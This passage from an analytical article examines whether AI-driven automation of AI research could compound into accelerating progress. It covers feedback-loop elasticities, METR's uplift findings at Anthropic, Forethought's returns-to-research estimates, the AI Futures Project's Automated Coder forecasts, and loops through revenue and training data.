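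The share rose so quickly that people have tried to project it forward. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with full automation plausibly close by the end of that year. He notes that other methods give similar dates. But the projection depends on the shape of the curve. At the average growth rate from February to August, the share would reach 100% before the middle of November, which is hard to believe since METR found in October that AI still mainly assisted people. Growth has to slow at some point, and it could slow well before 100% if the remaining tasks require the most judgement.

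## Whether the gains compound

Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index, and with coding agents they now gain 20. This could be a one-time speedup, after which the models keep gaining 20 points a year. Or the better models could write better research code, which leads to still better models, and the yearly gain grows from 20 points to 30 and then 45. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is consistent with both possibilities.

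Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. To see how the forecast can be so short, suppose the pace doubles each time a company completes two normal years of progress, and the company has just completed two in 12 months. Its pace then rises to four times normal, so the next two years of progress take 6 months, the two after that take 3, and the two after that take 1.5. Continued indefinitely, these periods add up to 12 months. If the gain was instead a single step, the company makes only two normal years of progress in the same 12 months.

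### How strong a loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI progress becomes a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. They describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. An example with invented numbers shows how the links combine:

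1. Algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, which makes new models 0.8% more capable.
2. Each 1% of extra capability lets a company find improvements 0.5% faster.
3. Multiplying the two elasticities gives 0.4, so 1% more efficiency leads to 0.4% more improvements per month.
4. Past improvements also affect research directly. They provide better tools, but they use up the easy ideas. Suppose this elasticity is 0.3.
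5. Adding the two loops gives a total of 0.7.

The total has to exceed 1 for growth to speed up because growth is measured in percentages. When efficiency doubles, a company has to find improvements more than twice as fast to increase its percentage growth. With a total of 0.7, it finds them only 1.62 times as fast, so growth slows to 81% of its earlier rate. With a total of 1, growth stays constant, and with a total of 1.2, it speeds up by 15%.

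Elasticities multiply along a loop, so one low elasticity can weaken the whole loop. If experiments have to wait for chips, for example, a much better coding agent may barely increase the number of improvements.

### The 15% threshold

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from efficiency > 1

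The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines staff, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. The estimate assumes that both triple every year, so the return is 1. The last factor is how much ECI scores rise as algorithms become more efficient. It is based on Epoch AI's data on how scores rise with training compute, and on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as more compute does. A tenfold gain in efficiency then adds about 15 points, which is 15 ÷ ln(10), or about 6.5, points per unit of natural log. For the gains to compound, the middle factor, which is how much each ECI point raises research productivity, has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive.

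Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%. The gains so far seem smaller. When Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies didn't clearly show any benefit from AI. By the spring of 2026, staff said Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Dividing 9% by 15% gives a loop strength of roughly 0.6.

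Both percentages are uncertain. The 9% relies on a survey result that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate, and it combines one model's uplift with another model's score. It also equates research effort with staff productivity, leaving out compute. The 15% threshold depends on how fast efficiency grows. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

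### What METR's findings add

METR finished its assessment of Anthropic after Cunningham and colleagues made their calibration, and its estimates suggest that the gain per point has risen since the spring. Calculating that gain requires an estimate of how much the models improved over those six months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the ECI is currently growing by 15 points a year, or about 7 points in six months. At nearly twice that pace, Anthropic's models would have gained about 14. The table uses both figures, and the last column applies Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 to allow for the role of compute.

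| Period and source of the uplift estimates | Researcher uplift | ECI points | Gain in staff output per point | Gain in research per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To spring 2026, staff survey | 1 to 4 | 16 | 9% | 5% |
| To spring 2026, Redwood Research's guess | 1 to 1.55 | 16 | 3% | 1.5% |
| Spring to October 2026, staff polls | 4 to 12 | 7–14 | 8–16% | 4–9% |
| Spring to October 2026, Redwood's guess and the uplift implied by METR's central figures | 1.55 to 4.2 | 7–14 | 7–14% | 4–8% |

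The last two rows give similar results, although one uses polls that METR considers very weak evidence and the other uses outside estimates. Every value in the last column is below 15%, but some are above 7%. So in October the loop was probably still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it was much closer to doing so than in the spring. Chan and colleagues also think that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but that newer systems are approaching it.

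A loop below the threshold can still double the pace of progress. Suppose growth in staff and chips alone would produce 10 ECI points a year, and every extra point of yearly progress improves research enough to add another half point. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or 20 points a year. Progress is twice as fast but stays at that rate, and it would fade if staff and chips stopped growing. Such a loop could explain METR's doubling, since Anthropic's inputs from outside the loop kept growing throughout. If every extra point added more than one further point, the sum would have no limit.

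The loop can also exceed the threshold for a while and then weaken, a temporary acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". If agents can improve only one of two processes that each use half of a training run's compute, then by Amdahl's law they can at most halve the compute the run needs. Natural ceilings, such as a chip's maximum speed, also limit how long gains can continue.

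METR sees signs that fully autonomous contributions from AI agents will soon play a larger role, according to The Indian Express. That would strengthen the feedback loop, because agents could improve parts of the process that still depend on people.

### Harder ideas and more AI researchers

In agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, sustaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, because people find the easy improvements first. AI research faces the same diminishing returns. But once AI systems can do all of the research, every improvement in software can also enlarge the workforce. If models need half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

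Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether software progress would speed up or slow down if the number of chips stayed fixed. The answer depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort when progress is steady. If r is 1.5, the number of researchers must double every 1.5 doublings of efficiency to keep progress steady. With full automation, it would double with every doubling of efficiency. The workforce would then grow faster than the difficulty of the work, so each doubling of efficiency would take less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling would take longer.

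Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. It chose this figure as a compromise between about eight months, from studies of training, and about four, from studies of the cost of running models. It compares such rates with growth in the number of researchers and concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so r is probably above 1.

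More recent estimates in the article by Chan and colleagues give central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The uncertainty is large, and two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1. To see how quickly progress could accelerate, they write the growth of software quality A as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is r. With full automation and no shortage of compute or data, E grows in proportion to A. Their average values are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of A makes growth about 1.31 times as fast. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes about 3.4. Progress would be ten times as fast after roughly a year and a half, and a year's worth at today's pace would take five weeks.

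A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles its output, which allows for no parallelisation penalty. If λ is instead 0.5 and r stays the same, β is 0.36 and each doubling of A makes growth only 1.10 times as fast. Reaching ten times the pace would then take about three years and eight months. Progress would still accelerate, but people would have far more time to notice and respond.

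The value of r is uncertain. Researchers estimated it from years when compute grew rapidly, so they may have credited better software with gains that came from larger training runs. With fixed chips, r could be lower. The return of 1 in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration would put a fully automated company on the boundary, though their figure isn't directly comparable because their measure of research effort includes compute. But most estimates of r leave out improvements in scaffolding and the later stages of training, and counting these would raise it.

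Full automation would also suddenly increase the supply of labour, before the feedback loop had completed its first cycle. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips for running models can produce about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person up to a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and assume that models as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's. Each AI researcher would have very few chips for experiments, so they could achieve far less than one would expect from their number.

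Training takes time too, often three months or more, so a company couldn't put a year's worth of improvements into a newly trained model every five weeks. It could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training, or keep training the same model. Forethought thinks such workarounds could be enough for an acceleration to continue, but nobody has shown how much they would help.

### From automated coding to research taste

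The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has modelled the steps from today's coding agents to full automation. A leading company reaches the first milestone, the Automated Coder, when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Until then, AI speeds up progress mainly by adding coding labour, which lets researchers run experiments sooner.

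In the next stage, AI systems take over research taste, and companies learn more from each experiment. Software efficiency then grows faster and, together with training compute, raises capability. The more capable models have better taste and coding skills. A later milestone is AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive work.

The first version of the model predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete. But nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. In August 2026, the group therefore added two other methods, based on company revenue and on coding uplift, its term for how much AI speeds up software engineers. It puts the most weight on coding uplift.

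Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI made coding twice as fast and that an Automated Coder would make it 20 times as fast. In the simple version of the model, the uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate, which he estimated at once every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028. His doubling time is cautious compared with Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That rise implies a doubling about every two months, or every three and a half after correcting for Mythos Preview's unusually high capability.

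METR's later assessment suggests his starting point was too low. If AI already made coding 4.2 times as fast in October, the same calculation gives an Automated Coder by about November 2027. Greenblatt, whose private estimate was among Kokotajlo's evidence, had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, according to thezvi.

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already brought Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because it switched to a newer version of METR's time-horizon data. The August forecasts were slightly earlier again. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier than the model's result because real progress had been about 75% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which would imply an Automated Coder in mid-2027. His colleague Brendan Halstead was more cautious. To allow for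 influences that the model leaves out, he lowered its probability of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. All the forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible and that governments don't intervene to slow them down.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But he chose the parameters for all of them by judgement, and the group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced its choices. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

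Two other changes affected the forecasts for the period after the Automated Coder. The group now simulates the training needed to put software improvements into a new model, which somewhat slows the predicted acceleration. But Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, now expects AI to acquire research taste faster, because early results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate comparison by Anthropic, in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people did 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. If such results also hold for decisions whose value becomes clear only months later, automated research could soon follow automated coding.

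### Loops through revenue and data

Better coding agents also bring in money, which companies can use to buy more chips. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, also citing unnamed sources.

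The revenue loop could be strong. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain in ECI. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, using ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points. If companies spent a constant share of revenue on compute and prices stayed the same, a tenfold increase in revenue would buy ten times as much compute, which would add about 15 points and raise revenue tenfold again. The loop's strength would therefore be about 1, compared with 0.6 for the direct loop, and the two strengths add together.

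The true figure is probably lower, because better models explain only part of the revenue growth. Companies have also devoted more of their chips to serving customers, for example. The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's growth to slow from tenfold a year to between five- and sevenfold. Compute prices don't stay constant either. In the spring, Todd noted that the price of renting compute had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. The world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so companies whose revenue grows faster than that are partly bidding against each other for the same chips.

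The revenue loop is also much slower than the direct one. A company can use a faster training script or a better agent in its own research almost immediately. But to turn sales into new computing capacity, it needs chips, buildings and electricity, and Chan and colleagues note that manufacturing and construction take years. Investors shorten the wait by paying for data centres before the revenue arrives, but local opposition can delay construction or stop it. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of such opposition in the first three months of 2026. Revenue from coding agents therefore can't explain much of an acceleration that began only a year ago. But it can keep compute growing, and the direct loop amplifies that growth.

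A feedback loop through data could run faster, because it doesn't require new buildings. Agents can build practice environments for the next stage of training, and the resulting model may build better ones. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, but that companies can keep making new environments and could automate much of the work. They cite AI researcher Beren Millidge's view that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, this loop could matter a great deal. It is weak for now, because OpenAI's agents succeed at building environments less than a third of the time.

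Environments are also easiest to build where a computer can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics. In biology, feedback often requires slow, expensive experiments. The data loop could therefore make models much better at AI research while their other abilities improve more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues consider this "narrow" acceleration more likely in the near term than one across all of a model's abilities.
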